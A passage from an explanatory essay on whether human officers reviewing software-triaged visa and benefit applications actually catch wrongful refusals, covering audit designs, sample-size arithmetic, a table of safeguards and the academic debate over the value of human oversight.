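The court doesn't grant visas, even to applicants who win. Mehrara won a new decision by a different officer. If Rosa won, her application would also go back to IRCC for a different officer to decide, but the judge would not order the department to change its triage rules. Unless IRCC sorted her file again and found the earlier visit, the new officer would probably receive it with her eligibility still undecided, as the first officer did.

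## How could one tell whether the human step protects people?

A court can send Rosa's application to a different officer, but it can't find out how often officers wrongly refuse people like her. That would require re-examining a large number of refusals, including those nobody contested. Governments and companies tend to offer simpler figures, all of which can look good even when officers refuse the wrong people.

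### What the usual figures show

If officers nearly always agree with the software, it may be very accurate, or they may be copying it. IRCC's blind check rules out copying. Some regulators have treated disagreement as a sign of real human involvement. In a review of 41 policies on human oversight, Green found guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. But people can disagree for bad reasons. Green cites research on American judges, who frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants and were often harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

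A high approval rate for referred applicants doesn't show that officers approve the right ones. In the earlier example, the software sent officers 2,060 eligible people and 1,940 ineligible ones. Officers who made no mistakes would approve 51.5% of them. Officers who approved 51.5% of the files at random would have the same approval rate, but they would wrongly refuse about 1,000 eligible people.

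A very short time per case, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, can prove that nobody read the file, but a longer time doesn't prove that anyone did. An average can also hide quick refusals. If an office approves half its files after eight minutes each and refuses the other half after ten seconds each, the average is about four minutes. Separate times for refusals would be much more useful.

Appeal results leave out everyone who didn't appeal. American health insurers must now publish their refusal rates, processing times and the share of appeals that succeed. According to *Public prior authorization data short on insight* in Becker's Hospital Review, the research organisation KFF found that the first reports offered "little insight into what gets approved or denied". Insurers can combine all kinds of treatment in one figure and don't have to give reasons for refusing.

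### Checking only the approvals

IRCC's blind check covers a tenth of the software's approvals. In the version of the example where officers wrongly refuse 16.5% of the eligible people they see, the software wrongly approves 60 people, and a check like IRCC's would cover about six of them. It would cover none of the 340 people whom officers wrongly refuse, so its results would stay the same even if that number doubled.

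DWP's control sample doesn't test whether refusals are correct, because the department counts every refusal of a flagged request as a correct referral. Neither DWP nor IRCC seems to publish such a test. Nalbandian reports that IRCC tracks the number of applications in each tier and the behaviour of visitors it has admitted, but doesn't mention any re-examination of refusals. DWP's list of safeguards doesn't include one either.

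Unemployment insurance in the United States shows that such a check is possible. State agencies must investigate random samples of the claims they deny as well as those they pay. According to a federal description of the survey, *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, each state must sample at least 150 denials a year for each of three reasons: the claimant had earned too little, had lost their job in a disqualifying way, or had failed a continuing condition such as looking for work. Investigators reread the file and also try to contact the claimant, former employers and anyone else with relevant information.

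The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page lists the survey's figures on improper denials in every state for 2024. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a brief from a workers' rights group, reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over ten years were improper. Among people denied for low earnings in 2023, the rate was 11% nationally, 26% in California and 35% in Georgia. The survey also helps identify causes, such as the wrong wage records that accounted for 98% of the errors in Georgia's low-earnings denials.

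The survey probably misses some wrongful denials. The investigators work for the state, and they examine only the issue on which the state denied the claim. They also never heard from the claimant in 43–57% of denials, depending on the category, compared with 19% of paid claims. The claimants they didn't hear from may be the ones who could have explained the mistake.

The American food aid programme, SNAP, has a similar measure, but it is easy to misread. In 2023, 44.5% of decisions to deny, end or suspend benefits contained an error, according to *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* from FNS, the federal agency in charge. Only 17% of the decisions were themselves wrong, and the other errors included late notices and unclear letters. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, counts every error in the following year's rate as a wrongful denial, which greatly exaggerates the problem.

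FRAC is more convincing about what the measure leaves out. An applicant who can't reach a caseworker for her required interview counts as properly denied. FRAC also points out that a state could score perfectly on payment accuracy by denying everyone. The bonuses that partly rewarded accurate denials ended in 2018, and from 2027 states with high payment error rates will have to pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits. Publishing both kinds of mistake may therefore change little if only one costs the agency money.

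### Testing for both kinds of mistake

A visa department could extend IRCC's blind check to cover refusals:

1. The software puts some randomly chosen would-be approvals, unmarked, among the files that officers decide in full.
2. A random draw sends half of the referred files to officers in these mixed batches and the other half in the ordinary way.
3. The department compares how often officers refuse the referred files in each half.
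4. A second officer decides a random sample of the refused cases afresh, without knowing that anyone has refused them.
5. If the two officers disagree, an investigator contacts the applicant and looks for the facts that would settle the matter.

Suppose officers refuse 480 of 1,000 referred files in the mixed batches and 530 of 1,000 in the ordinary ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. The department could conclude that the missing approval, or the harder pile, makes officers stricter. It still wouldn't know whether the extra 50 refusals were wrong, because stricter officers can also be more accurate.

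Another test is to compare people just above and just below the approval threshold. If officers used to approve 99.1% of the group above it and 98.9% of the group below it, the two groups are practically alike. If officers now refuse 1% of the first group in mixed batches and 8% of the second in ordinary batches, the sorting probably caused the difference.

The second officer's decisions need careful interpretation because he makes mistakes too. In the example, officers refuse 2,086 referred applicants, 340 of them wrongly (16%). A second officer with the same error rates but independent errors would approve 459 of the 2,086 (22%). But 175 of those he approved would be ineligible, and he would again refuse 56 of the 340 wrongly refused applicants. If both officers share a prejudice, he will miss many more wrongful refusals. The investigator is there to correct this, but even she can establish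 only that Rosa went home last time, not that Rosa would go home again. The only direct test would be to admit some refused visitors at random and see who leaves, which few governments would try.

The test shouldn't harm the people in it. If an officer would refuse someone the software approved, the department could let the approval stand unless the officer found something new, such as a forged document. The department should also reopen every refusal that turns out to be wrong.

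### How many refusals to check

The number depends on how common wrongful refusals are and how precise the answer needs to be. If *p* is the expected share of refusals that are wrong and *d* is the margin of error, a random sample at 95% confidence needs:

1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

To estimate a share of wrong refusals of about 5% to within two percentage points, the department should check 457 refusals (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² = 456.2, rounded up). If 23 of them were wrong, it could conclude that the true share was probably between 3% and 7%. The number to check is nearly the same whether the department refuses 20,000 people a year or 2 million.

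Narrowing the margin of error to one percentage point would take a sample of 1,825 refusals. Comparing groups also takes a larger sample, since a department that wanted a two-point margin for each of five nationalities would need about 457 refusals from each. A specimen report from the Department of Labor estimates from 128 earnings-related denials that 11.55% were improper, give or take 5.95 points. A sample of that size can reveal a serious problem, but it is too small to rank states with similar rates.

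At the earlier price of 20 per review, checking 457 refusals would cost 9,140, less than the harm of ten wrongful refusals at 1,000 each. Contacting applicants would cost more, but a large department could easily afford it.

The share of refusals that are wrong can fall even if officers refuse the same share of eligible people. If officers received 2,000 more applications from clearly ineligible people and refused them all, the share of wrongful refusals would fall from 16% to 8%, but officers would still be refusing the same 340 eligible people. The department should therefore also publish the estimated number of wrongful refusals.

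### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Few of the common safeguards have had a direct test in visa or benefit offices.

| Safeguard | Best evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the system's scores | In the Serengeti experiment, people did worse when they saw the model's guess | Officers infer the result from the task they receive |
| Mixing in low-risk cases | DWP's staff refuse flagged requests more often than others without knowing which are flagged | Low-risk cases are too rare to change what staff expect |
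| Written reasons tied to the file | Canadian judges have set aside refusals whose reasons ignored the evidence | Software supplies reasons that merely sound right |
| A second signature | No direct test | The second person trusts the first |
| Telling applicants how the software sorted them | No direct test, though Medicaid notices let people correct the data | Fraudsters learn something about the rules |
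| Publishing changes to the approval threshold | No direct test, though former EviCore staff described how a hidden change could raise refusals | The published figures are too general to interpret |

Hiding scores has the most support. Green also cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing an algorithm's suggestion. But hiding everything could hurt Rosa. If the officer doesn't know that the software looked for an earlier visit and found none, he has no reason to ask about an old passport. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a similar risk with Avola, a Dutch tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. In a hypothetical case, the tool uses out-of-date records, the caseworker doesn't notice, and an eligible person loses out even though a human had the final say. Hiding the rating but showing the officer which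 facts the software couldn't confirm would be better.

Telling Rosa the same thing might help even more. If she got a message saying "We found no earlier visit under this passport", she could send her old passport the same day, and a fraudster would learn little from it that he couldn't guess. If an officer refused her anyway, she would have some evidence of how her application was sorted, which Canadian applicants have struggled to get.

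Written reasons are useful mainly if the officer has to connect them to particular documents, and they are less useful when software drafts them. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that people can supervise a tool with a narrow job, but that to check a general-purpose AI's analysis they must already know the right answer or work it out themselves. An officer who works it out saves little time, but one who doesn't may sign a letter like Kémy Adé's.

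A second signature is the weakest of these safeguards unless the second person decides without seeing the first person's decision. It can do harm if it applies to the wrong decision, as when Britain's old streaming tool required an extra check to approve applications rated red. Supervisor approval is among the measures that Green lists as still needing evaluation.

Publishing threshold changes would help outsiders interpret the other figures, though it wouldn't make any officer more careful. For example, IRCC could keep its rules secret and still announce that a change in March had raised the share of applicants sent to officers from 40% to 55%. Without that announcement, outsiders couldn't tell whether the rise came from a stricter threshold or a change in who applied.

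### The case against relying on human oversight

In 2022 Green argued that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. The evidence suggested that people could not reliably correct algorithms, so the requirement gave false reassurance and made it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. The requirement also shifted blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who used it. For example, after Detroit police arrested a black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

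Canada's visitor visa assessment fits part of this argument. IRCC rated the system as nearly harmless to people's rights partly because of the officers' role in refusals, although the department had no published evidence about how well officers decided those cases.

Green would require an agency to show that its form of human oversight works before the agency adopts an algorithm, through experiments first with members of the public and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. None of the existing policies required such experiments. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, similarly concluded that governments should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

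Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, since people have caught automated errors in some settings. They propose that for oversight to work, the overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and want to reduce the risk. A visa officer meets the first condition because he can approve Rosa's application. He may not meet the second if he doesn't know that a record is missing, and a demanding daily target could weaken both his control over his actions and his desire to reduce the risk.

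Green's evidence about people who overrule advice also applies less directly to approvals-only automation, where the officer receives no recommendation. But a government can still use the officer's signature to deflect questions about who gets referred.

Recent work gives each side some support. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that a fairer AI reduced gender bias in the experiment with Italian and German professionals. This supports Green's view that governments should fix the algorithm instead of relying on someone to catch its mistakes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that researchers don't yet understand what makes oversight effective, but they define oversight more broadly than Green does. Their definition can include developers who look for patterns across many cases and compliance officers who can order changes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues would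 judge all oversight by how far it reduces harm, so a regular check of refusals would also be a form of human oversight.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would wait, which makes sense for a new system. But stopping a system that already approves large numbers of people would send all the easy cases back to the queue and delay everyone, including Rosa. A department with such a system could keep it running and start checking a random sample of the department's refusals now.
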